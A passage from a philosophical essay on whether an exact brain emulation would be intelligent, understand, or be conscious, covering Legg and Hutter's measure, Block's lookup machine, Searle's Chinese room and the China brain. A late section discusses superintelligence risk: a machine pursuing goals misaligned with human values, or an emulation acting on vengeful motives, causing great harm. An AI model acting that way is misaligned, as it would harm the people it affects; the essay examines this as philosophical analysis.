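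The test can also be too easy. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block puts its length at two hundred lines of code, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. So passing Turing's test is weak evidence of intelligence without some idea of how the machine did it.

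Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that does without a human judge. They collected definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's score is

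$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
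- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. If an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. A more complicated formula, $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, fits the same four numbers but gives 58, which would be marked wrong.

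A toy version with two environments shows how the sum works. Both are games with two buttons, "up" and "down". In the steady game, press number $k$ pays $2^{-k}$ if it is "up" and nothing if it is "down", so the first press can earn a half, the second a quarter, and so on. In the alternating game, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, press number $k$ pays $2^{-k}$ if it differs from the previous press. The first press pays nothing. Say that the shortest programs for the two games are 3 and 5 bits long. (Real ones would be longer.)

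Ann plays both games, and always starts with "up". In the steady game this pays, so she sticks to it and earns $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$. In the alternating game her first "up" earns nothing, so she tries "down" and earns $\frac14$. She presses "down" again and earns nothing, then "up" and earns $\frac1{16}$. By now she has seen the pattern, and she alternates from then on, which earns another $\frac1{16}$ in total. Her total reward is $\frac38$, so her score is

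$$\Upsilon(\text{Ann}) = 2^{-3} \times 1 + 2^{-5} \times \tfrac{3}{8} = 0.125 + 0.012 \approx 0.137$$

An exact emulation of Ann makes the same presses, so it also scores 0.137. If Ann's play varied, $V$ would be an average over the ways she might play, and the emulation would have the same average.

Nobody can calculate the full sum for a real person. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and switching languages can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting those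 environments.

These are serious problems for ranking different agents, but they don't affect the comparison between a brain and its emulation. $V$ is the same for both in every environment, so the totals are equal whatever the weights are. Legg and Hutter don't know how high the human score is, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If so, the brain and its emulation would have the same modest score.

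### Goals, learning and efficiency

Other definitions don't depend purely on inputs and outputs. In his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He takes using information to mean performing computations that embody the laws of the world, such as logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities, so his definition is partly about what happens inside the system. He takes attaining a goal to mean doing as well as possible at several competing goals. The definition has to include the goal because a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments".

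An exact emulation also does well by this definition. If the computational theory of mind is true, as Pinker believes, the emulation performs the same computations as the brain. It also has the same goals, because it copies the circuits and chemistry behind a person's wants. Intelligence in this sense is always relative to the task and the setting, so an emulated Einstein would be as intelligent as Einstein at physics, in settings where Einstein could have done physics, and would share his weaknesses elsewhere.

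In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to definitions based on skill alone, because a programmer can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. According to Pinker's figures, GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years. Chollet's measure would rate the child as more intelligent even if the two spoke equally well.

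An emulation of that child would learn as quickly as the child, so the two also score equally under Chollet's definition. But an emulation of a forty-year-old physicist has forty years of memories when switched on, and an assessor who counted those memories as built-in knowledge for the emulation but as experience for the physicist would score them differently. The fair method is to measure both from the moment of the copy, when they know the same things and need the same amount of practice to learn anything new.

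An emulation could count as less intelligent than the person it copied if the definition of intelligence includes efficiency. Legg and Hutter list several such definitions, including Ray Kurzweil's "ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". A brain runs on about 20 watts, while even the model of a mouse's cortex needed a supercomputer. An early human emulation would probably use far more energy than a brain, which would make it less intelligent by Kurzweil's definition. Legg and Hutter think such definitions are mistaken. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. This seems right, since a drop in the price of electricity would make an emulation cheaper to run without making it more intelligent.

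### No body, no senses, no new memories

The general argument also assumes that the emulation matches the brain's inputs and outputs, which are spikes that arrive and leave along nerves. A person's inputs are sights and sounds, and their outputs are words and movements. An exact emulation therefore matches the brain, but it matches the person only if something converts a camera image or typed text into the right incoming spikes and turns the outgoing spikes into words. Aaronson's simulated study would have to do this conversion for Einstein.

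Without such a connection, the emulation does nothing anyone can see. It can't answer Turing's judge or press Ann's buttons. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without acting on its surroundings, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

This can't be complete, because people who are completely paralysed don't answer questions, yet nobody concludes that they have stopped being intelligent. Block deals with such cases by distinguishing a disposition from a capacity. A system has a disposition to answer sensibly if it would do so when asked. It has the capacity if it would do so when asked, provided that certain internal conditions held, such as working nerves and a wish to reply. Paralysed people, brains kept alive in vats and emulations without bodies all lack the disposition but have the capacity. If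 intelligence is a capacity, the bodiless emulation is as intelligent as its original.

A definition of intelligence in terms of capacities needs some limit, or everything would count as having almost any ability. Block's example is that Jimmy Carter doesn't have the capacity to bear children just because surgeons in some possible world give him a womb. A keyboard link adds very little to an emulated brain, because it only passes signals in and out. The body of Eon's virtual fly did much more, since it supplied the walking. A fair test of the bodiless emulation would connect it to something that does none of the thinking.

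Cutting off the senses alone makes less difference at first. The emulation would match a brain without sensory input, which keeps thinking. But synapses keep changing, and nobody knows what a human brain would be like after a year without any input. If the brain lost its ability to reason, the emulation probably would too. It would still match the brain, but it would no longer be as intelligent as the person was when copied.

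If the emulation's memory is frozen, it no longer matches the original brain, because with fixed synapses it can hold new information only in its ongoing activity, which fades quickly. It might pass a very short Turing test, but in an hour-long one it would forget how the conversation began.

The games show what it would lose. In the most extreme case, the program resets the emulated Ann to her starting state before every press. Her first press is always "up", so she now presses "up" every time. She still earns everything in the steady game but nothing in the alternating one, and her score falls from 0.137 to 0.125. The drop is small only because the steady game happens to pay for "up". If it had paid for "down" instead, the real Ann would have switched after one failure and earned a half, while the reset Ann would have kept pressing "up" and earned nothing.

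By Chollet's definition, a frozen emulation would have hardly any intelligence, because it can't acquire a lasting skill. That seems too harsh. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he still scored above average on an IQ test. Unlike the frozen emulation, though, he could still learn some physical skills. Block calls something intelligent if it has any thought or reason, however little. A frozen emulation of Einstein that could follow a proof for half a minute would arguably be intelligent in that sense.

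### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's main target was the idea that the right behaviour, or the capacity for it, is *enough* for intelligence. He imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up its replies. Only finitely many conversations are short enough for people to type in an hour. A very large team of programmers could in principle list all of them in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. The machine then works as follows:

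1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

If the programmers did their job, the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. But in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

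Nobody could build this machine. Block roughly estimates that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, so there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly is a claim about what the word means, and one possible case of sensible responses without intelligence refutes it. The objection that the machine fails once the hour is over doesn't work, because the programmers could prepare for a longer test, and no human could keep going for five hundred years either.

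Legg and Hutter accept that a machine that does well in a huge range of environments is intelligent by their definition, even if it works by an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table". That is reasonable for engineers who care how well something works, but it means calling a machine intelligent when, as far as anyone can tell, it does no reasoning.

The example also creates a problem for Aaronson, who regards a concept as coherent if people could recognise an instance of it when they saw one. Pinker complained that this standard "combines the subjective with the hypothetical". Block's machine gives that complaint some support, because anyone who talked to it would judge it intelligent, and would be mistaken if Block is right.

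An exact emulation avoids this objection because it computes its replies instead of storing them. It stores the state of each neuron and the strength of each synapse, and runs them forward to work out what to say. Even with several numbers for each synapse, that is perhaps $10^{16}$ numbers, compared with $10^{1500}$ conversations in the table. A second hour of conversation needs no extra table, because the program keeps solving the same equations. Nobody wrote the answers in advance, so when the emulated Einstein of 1904 arrives at special relativity, he isn't repeating something a programmer put in.

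An Einstein emulation's intelligence should belong to the emulation, even though its ability to learn was copied from him. Block says that if programmers build a machine that can really learn and solve problems, its intelligence belongs to it, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. The emulation would only be echoing Einstein if it worked like Block's example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones shows no intelligence of his own, and his method works only while the grandmasters keep supplying moves. Einstein supplies nothing to the emulation after the scan.

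Block himself wasn't convinced that emulations are intelligent. Later in the same paper, he describes computers that predict everything a person would do by calculating the states of the person's particles, neurons or psychological mechanisms, and calls them "arguably" unintelligent. In his view, a machine that calculated the states of your particles while you did philosophy would be imitating philosophy without doing any. He admits that his case is incomplete, and only sketches an argument about the psychological version. In place of the computer, he imagines a tiny person inside a robot's head who speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese that describes your mind. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The tiny person deduces that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and causes the robot to make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

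In a footnote, Block adds that some systems run by little people *are* intelligent. He thinks this one isn't, because the causal relations among its states "do not mirror the causal relations among our mental states". For an emulation, then, the important question is whether the causal relations inside the computer mirror those in the brain. They do in one way, because changing the number that represents one neuron's charge would change the numbers for the neurons it connects to, just as the real charges would change. But in an ordinary computer no stored number acts directly on another, because a processor reads and rewrites all of them. Someone who thinks this difference matters should say that an ordinary computer can't run an exact emulation. A chip with a separate physical circuit for each neuron still could.

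The pattern of dependence seems more important than its route through the hardware, because the pattern makes the reply fit the question. Chalmers goes further and holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. If he is right, the emulation meets Block's condition. Block disagrees with him about whether the emulation really shares the brain's causal structure, but the lookup machine clearly doesn't share it.

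### Whether submarines swim

The linguist Noam Chomsky regards this kind of dispute as a decision about words, and compares asking whether machines think to asking whether submarines swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and they didn't settle this by studying submarines. If Chomsky is right, people may or may not come to call emulations intelligent, and neither choice would be a mistake.

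Block considers a similar objection, that by looking inside the machine he is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies that people already use the word in a way that allows appearances to mislead. Someone who takes Jones for a chess genius and then finds out about the second board will say they were wrong about him, not that they have changed the meaning of "genius". Similarly, a jeweller who refuses to call iron pyrites gold is pointing out a real difference, even though the two look alike.

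So some choices of words reflect differences that matter, including the choice of whether to call the lookup machine or the emulation intelligent. Someone who knew the emulation was answering would expect it to handle a question no programmer had thought of and to learn a new game, neither of which the lookup machine could do. By contrast, calling a submarine's motion "swimming" doesn't help anyone predict where it will go.

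Block's argument doesn't require an intelligent machine to work like a human. He imagines Martians who behave like people, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but turn out to process information quite differently. He says it would be chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent because of this difference. He rules out only systems whose processing is too simple, and he admits he can't say exactly what the necessary "richness" is. If richness depends on how the processing is organised, an exact emulation has the same richness as the original brain.

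Chomsky's comparison works better when applied to the emulation and the brain, which behave the same way and, at the level of neurons, for the same reasons. Someone who knows this and still asks whether the emulation is intelligent might be asking whether it understands anything or is conscious, and those questions may have real answers. But if they are only asking whether the word "intelligent" applies to silicon, Chomsky is probably right that there is nothing to discover.

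In case there is no single thing called intelligence, Chalmers suggests comparing systems on particular cognitive capacities instead, such as the ability to write programs or to solve a certain kind of problem. An exact emulation has every such capacity that its original has. Someone who reserved "intelligent" for living brains would still have to agree that the emulated Einstein could do physics as well as Einstein.

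## Whether an emulation would understand anything

People can follow instructions correctly without knowing what the result means. The philosopher John Searle argued from this that running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. His argument also applies to brain emulations, so he could have accepted that Aaronson's machine would print out special relativity and still denied that it understood any physics.

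In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and the rules tell him which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols they pass in are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

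The thought experiment, known as the Chinese room, was originally aimed at a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a customer in a story storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, the program can infer that he didn't eat it. Searle says the program lacks intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. The customer's belief that his hamburger is burnt is about the hamburger, but the man in the room doesn't know that any of his symbols refer to food.

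### The brain simulator reply

Schank's program didn't work like a brain, so someone could accept Searle's verdict on it and still think an emulation would understand. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT raised this objection with Searle before he published, and he called it the brain simulator reply. They imagined a program that copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argued that anyone who denies that this machine understands the story must also deny that she does.

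Searle found this reply odd coming from AI researchers, because he thought their main idea was that one can understand the mind without studying the brain. His objection may be fair to the researchers of 1980, but it doesn't affect Aaronson, who used the example of a brain only to show that a machine with certain abilities is possible.

In Searle's main answer, the man in the room instead operates a huge set of water pipes joined by valves, and each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the far end.

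According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone suggests that the two understand it together, Searle asks them to imagine the man doing the whole thing in his head. He concludes that an emulation copies the wrong things about the brain, because it reproduces the pattern of the firings (their "formal structure") but not the brain's power to produce states that are about something.

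In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle grants that a computer can simulate the operations of a brain in the same sense as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. Penrose thinks no program could do what a brain does, but Searle thinks one could behave in exactly the same way and still understand nothing.

The man in the water-pipe story passes signals from one pipe to another, and he can report that he understood nothing while he did so. But engineers could replace him by letting the pressure in one pipe open the next valve, much as one neuron excites another. Without his report, the only remaining reason to think that the system doesn't understand Chinese would be that it's hard to believe pipes and valves could understand a language.

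I don't put much weight on this intuition, because the system would be so unlike any familiar plumbing. There would be up to 430 trillion synapses to copy. If each neuron fires once a second, a man who turns one valve a second may need nearly 14 million years to reproduce one second of reading.

 

### The argument in steps

Behind the stories about rooms and pipes is a short argument, which Searle repeated with small changes for decades:

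1. Programs are formal. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their shape, whatever they stand for.
2. Minds have contents. The belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Form is not enough for content. Nobody can get from the shapes of symbols to what they mean just by following rules about the shapes.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce a mind.
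5. Brains cause minds, and do so through specific biological powers.
6. So anything else that causes a mind must have powers equal to the brain's, and it can't get them just by running a program.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third step. The man has all the rules he needs to manipulate the Chinese symbols, but he still doesn't know what they mean.

The argument is too quick to apply what is true of programs to the computers that run them. A program on paper does nothing, but a running computer is a physical object in which some events cause others. Searle replies that these physical effects can't be the source of understanding, because the same program could run on something without them, such as water pipes. But this reply works only if the pipes wouldn't understand, which is the point in dispute.

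Any machine that runs an exact emulation has the same pattern of causal dependence as the brain. Chalmers thinks this pattern is enough for a mind, while Searle calls it a "formal shadow" of what the brain does. The Chinese room thought experiment can't settle the disagreement, because a person following rules about Chinese symbols would feel the same whichever of them is right.

### Einstein's brain as a book

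The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their 1981 collection *The Mind's I*. The book also includes Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", which is very similar to Aaronson's example but came forty years earlier and doesn't involve a computer.

In the dialogue, a tortoise describes to Achilles an enormous book that records Einstein's brain, with a page for each neuron. Each page lists how much input makes the neuron fire, which other pages it connects to, and how strong those connections are. It also gives rules for changing these numbers as the neuron is used, so the book can learn. Separate tables convert spoken words into activity in the hearing neurons, and activity in the neurons that control the mouth into speech.

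A patient reader could use the book to hold a conversation by working through the integrate-and-fire loop with a pencil. Suppose page 17 has a threshold of 3 and a current total of 2. A signal from page 52 adds 1, so neuron 17 fires. The reader resets its total to 0 and turns to the pages it connects to, perhaps adding 2 on page 80 and subtracting 1 on page 91. After an immense number of such steps, the reader can look up the sounds of Einstein's reply in the tables.

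Unlike Block's lookup machine, the book contains no prewritten replies. A reader who knew neither German nor physics could use it to work out what Einstein would have said about a theory published after his death. If the reply contained new and correct physics, it would be strange to credit the reader with the discovery. Hofstadter suggests that the thinking belongs to the whole process of working through the book, and that this thinking is as much Einstein's as the thinking his neurons did.

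Searle reviewed the collection in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. He didn't discuss the Einstein book, but he used a similar machine to make the opposite point. When the body is short of water, secretions from the kidneys lead to the production of angiotensin, which sets off neurons in the hypothalamus. This process causes a large part of thirst. Searle imagines a computer that simulates it with millions or billions of old beer cans, powered by windmills. The cans bang into each other in exact correspondence with the neuron firings, and at the end a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it.

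Searle thinks it is absurd to call this machine thirsty. He points out that Hofstadter and Dennett can't just say that it *might* be, because if the mind is a program, any machine that runs the right program must have the mental states that go with it.

Thirst is a convenient example for Searle because it is a feeling and the beer cans don't need water. If the same cans emulated Einstein's brain, they would produce physics that other people could check and use. Someone could reasonably be sure that the cans aren't thirsty but much less sure that they don't understand relativity.

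### The systems reply

The most common answer to Searle, the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. In Hofstadter's version, the book and the reader together understand relativity, though the reader alone doesn't.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head, even outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle concludes that it can't understand Chinese either.

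That last step is doubtful, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which parts of the brain solve tensor equations to help people catch cricket balls, though most of those people couldn't solve one themselves. So the man could sincerely report that he knows no Chinese while something in his head understands it.

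David Cole, another philosopher, supports this by considering how the room would answer personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese what the speaker had for breakfast, the answer will reflect someone else's memories, opinions and personality, not Searle's. Cole concludes that any understanding the program creates would belong to a mind distinct from Searle's, so Searle's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence that such understanding is absent.

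Cole's point is especially strong for an emulation. If the man memorised a copy of a particular Chinese woman's brain, he would answer questions about her childhood without knowing what he was saying. If someone asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but the same question in Chinese would get a yes. Searle believes the English answer and dismisses the Chinese one, but the fact that the man doesn't understand Chinese isn't enough reason to do so.

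The memorising is also much harder to imagine than Searle's description suggests. The man would have to store the strength of every synapse in the woman's brain, in a brain with about as many synapses. Searle says in his review that the impossibility of this is irrelevant, and he is right for a point of principle. But a man who could do it would be so unlike any real person that it is hard to be confident about what would be going on in his head.

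Searle also objects that if taking in information, processing it and giving out results is enough for understanding, his stomach understands things too, because someone could describe digestion that way. This objection works better against some versions of the systems reply than others. A defender of Schank's program may have trouble explaining how the program differs from a stomach, but a defender of emulation can say that the emulation, unlike a stomach, has the same causal organisation as a brain that understands Chinese.

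### The exchange with Dennett

In June 1982, The New York Review of Books printed Dennett's letter answering Searle's review, together with Searle's response. They quarrelled partly over a misquotation. Searle had written that it was implausible for a person and "bits of paper" to understand Chinese together, but Hofstadter and Dennett had quoted him five times as saying "a few slips of paper". Searle called this a fabrication. Dennett apologised for the mistake but said it made no difference to the argument.

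This reflected a real disagreement about whether the system's size matters. Dennett thought either phrase made the system sound too much like a man on his own. He suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and all its staff, a system that might well have abilities no single part has. Searle replied that even a system that big would have no way of attaching meanings to its symbols.

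Dennett also argued that people, not their brains, understand English. Searle had called this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that the example depends on the verb, since a stomach may digest pizza but doesn't enjoy it. In his view, it is a mistake to look for the part of a person that enjoys pizza, and Searle made the same mistake when he argued that a system couldn't understand Chinese because none of its parts did.

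Searle said he had never argued this. He accepted that wholes can have properties that their parts lack, as water is liquid although no single molecule is. He argued instead that neither the man nor the whole system has any way to connect the symbols to what they mean.

This objection is fairly convincing for the original room, where the rules only connect symbols with other symbols, but less so for an emulation. The Chinese speaker learned her word for hamburger partly by seeing and eating hamburgers, which changed her synapses, and the emulation copies those changes. If someone connected it to a camera and a robot arm, it could pick out a hamburger when asked for one.

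Searle gave the same answer as before about a robot of this kind. If he were inside it, some of the symbols he received would come from a camera and some of those he sent out would move an arm, but he wouldn't know this. His answer has the same weakness, because he assumes that the man inside would share any understanding the robot had.

### Storms and sums

Searle argues that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make us wet or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. In his view, people who expect a simulation to understand are confusing it with a duplicate.

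The comparison is unconvincing for things a computer can really do. A computer that simulates someone adding 17 and 25 gets 42, which is the actual sum. Dennett's example is a program that runs an oil refinery, which really controls the refinery rather than simulating control. Hofstadter and Dennett ask whether a mind is more like milk or a song. A simulated cow gives no milk, but a song is still the same song when someone plays it on another instrument.

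Searle denies that even a pocket calculator really does arithmetic. His calculator displays 9 when he enters 3 × 3, but it doesn't understand that "3" means 3. He says that the calculator manipulates symbols and people interpret them as arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this, on Searle's view, as only "as-if" calculation.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, takes a middle position, arguing that such devices literally compute, but only because someone has assigned meanings to their internal states. On this view, the calculator does add, thanks to the people who designed and labelled it. That seems right for calculators, but it would be an odd account of a mind, since Einstein's thoughts were about light whether or not anyone had labelled his neurons.

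An emulation seems more like Einstein than like the calculator in this respect. A shopkeeper can decide whether the calculator's "3" stands for pounds or sheep, and it will work just as well either way. It is much harder to see how anyone could decide that an emulated Einstein's remarks about light were about sheep. The states that produce those remarks came from a brain that had spent years seeing light and reading about it, and they would guide a robot arm to a lamp.

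The storm comparison shows only that simulating something doesn't always produce it. It leaves open whether understanding is more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or more like addition, which it does. Settling that requires an account of what understanding consists of, and Searle says it depends on the causal powers of the brain.

### Which causal powers?

Searle claims that to think, a machine needs whatever powers enable brains to produce minds, and that running a program doesn't provide them. He doesn't claim that only living tissue can think. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle 1990) says that, for all we know, a thinking machine could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In a letter to The New York Review of Books the same year, he denied ever holding that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious.

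Dennett complained that Searle never said what these causal powers were. By Dennett's account, Searle had agreed in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could control a human body exactly as a brain does. Any powers the chip lacked would therefore make no difference to behaviour, including what the person said about their own thoughts. Dennett asked where the physical effects of these powers would show up, if they were physical at all. He pointed out that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and thought the same should hold for brains.

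Searle replied that two machines can do the same job in different ways. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. He said that mental states are real features of the brain and that neurons cause them, just as the behaviour of molecules makes water liquid.

The locomotives show that identical behaviour can have different causes, but an engineer can point to the boiler in one and the motor in the other. Searle can point to many differences between a brain and a computer, but he can't say which of them matters for understanding.

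This doesn't prove Searle wrong, because people can know that something has a power without knowing what gives it that power. Sailors knew that lemons prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. Many people thought the acid prevented it, and the British navy switched to limes, which are just as sour but contain much less of the vitamin. Searle could say that people who build emulations make a similar mistake by copying the neurons' firings when something else in the brain produces understanding.

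But the navy could discover its mistake, because sailors who were given limes sometimes got scurvy. If Searle is right, an emulation without understanding would do and say everything the original person would, so no test of its behaviour could reveal that the builders had copied the wrong thing. They would need a theory of how brains produce understanding, and Searle says the relevant processes are still largely unknown.

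One of his own concessions makes the problem harder. In the 1982 review, he considers a Chinese-speaking woman whose neurons have lost their connections to each other. A tiny and extremely fast demon in her head restores them by making all the connections in the right order. Searle says that she would obviously understand Chinese, because the demon has restored the powers of her brain. The demon needn't know any Chinese, just like the man with the pipes. So it doesn't matter to Searle who or what carries the signals between neurons, provided that the neurons themselves are still there. He would have to say what a neuron contributes to understanding apart from receiving signals and sending them on. (Other philosophers have pressed this point by imagining someone who replaces the neurons themselves, one at a time.)

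My overall view of the argument is that it succeeds against anyone who thinks good answers are enough to prove understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument is much weaker against an exact emulation than against a program that only reproduces a person's answers, because the emulation also shares the causal organisation that produces those answers. Searle gives no independent reason to deny that this organisation is the causal power he thinks understanding requires.

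### Searle on superintelligence

In October 2014 Searle applied his view to superintelligence in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review for The New York Review of Books. One of the books he reviewed was *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. MIRI, a research institute concerned with that danger, quotes the review's main passages in its response, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

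Searle argued that a machine can't have a real motive, malicious or otherwise, unless it is conscious. In his view, computers only behave as if they had beliefs and desires, and "literally speaking" they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He therefore thought that superintelligent computers rising up on their own to kill people were "not a real danger", though he accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight.

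This conclusion doesn't follow, even if Searle is right about understanding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quote, says the main worry is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of goals that don't quite match human values. Such a machine could do enormous harm without hating anyone. Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. He says in a footnote that he thinks a machine could have true intentionality, but he doesn't assume this.

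An emulated person is a slightly different case, because its behaviour would reflect human motives. If the original person was resentful and vengeful, the emulation would make the plans that person would have made and carry them out if it could. Searle would say that it had no real resentment, but its victims would be harmed all the same.

### What the emulation could still do

Searle's view does not limit what an emulation can do. In his reply to Dennett, he agreed that a robot controlled by beer cans could in principle simulate human behaviour exactly without having any mental states. The same must be true of an emulated Einstein. It would answer physicists' questions, notice mistakes in their arguments and, if Aaronson is right, produce general relativity. The theory would be just as correct, and physicists could test it in the usual way.

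Refusing to call the emulation intelligent wouldn't change any of this or help anyone predict what the emulation would do. Someone who learns that it lacks the causal powers Searle thinks understanding requires should expect the same behaviour as before. Even Searle would probably find it easiest to predict the emulated Einstein by asking what a person who understood physics would say.

The refusal could still be correct, because a word can mark a real difference that has no effect on behaviour. If Searle is right, there is such a difference between Einstein and his emulation. Aaronson left it to people to understand what the emulations discovered, and on Searle's view those people would be the first to understand it.

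## Whether intelligence requires consciousness

Even if an emulated Einstein understood relativity, he might feel nothing while he worked on it. Philosophers use *consciousness* for felt experience, such as a headache, the look of a red apple or the pleasure of finishing a proof. In Thomas Nagel's terms, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, which is probably true of a bat and probably not of a stone.

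In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. He takes intelligence to concern what a system can do, and borrows Legg and Hutter's definition. An ant that learns its way home across a desert is arguably intelligent in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. Understanding may also be separate from consciousness. Searle later restated his Chinese room argument as an argument about consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original version doesn't directly support a conclusion about consciousness. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating any feeling, or that a robot has the experiences of a dog without understanding language.

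A person can deny that an emulation feels anything and still call it intelligent. In 1950, Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious but thought he could discuss thinking machines without solving the mystery. Whether an emulation is conscious still matters for other reasons, such as whether it deserves sympathy. Aaronson's Einstein would wait decades for the result of an experiment, but there would be reason to feel sorry for him only if he experienced the wait.

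### A nation that plays the part of a brain

Functionalists think a state is a pain because of its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. In the same way, anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is true, an exact emulation of someone in pain is in pain, because its states have the same causes and effects.

Block (1978), in *The China Brain* (an extract from "Troubles with Functionalism"), objects that functionalism is "guilty of liberalism", meaning that it attributes minds to things that have none. His example is the population of China. Each citizen gets a list of phone numbers and calls everyone on it when their own phone rings. The calls carry no message, but the lists make the pattern of calls match the pattern of firing in the brain of a person in pain. A functionalist has to say that the nation is then in pain, even if every citizen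 is comfortable, and Block finds this implausible.

He argues that if a system can have the right causal organisation without any pain, then pain can't simply be that organisation. He doesn't argue that the nation would behave differently from a person. If the calls controlled a robot body, it would wince and ask for an aspirin. "The Game", a 1961 short story by Anatoly Mickevich, illustrates the difference. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking, but the students did translate the sentence.

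Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that China has far too few people. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they put the minimum at $10^{30,000,000}$. A hundred million on-off cells can form roughly that many patterns, so the figure seems to allow one person for each possible pattern of input. If each person plays one neuron instead, 86 billion people are enough, which is about ten times the world's population. The reply therefore doesn't help much when the argument is about a neuron-by-neuron emulation.

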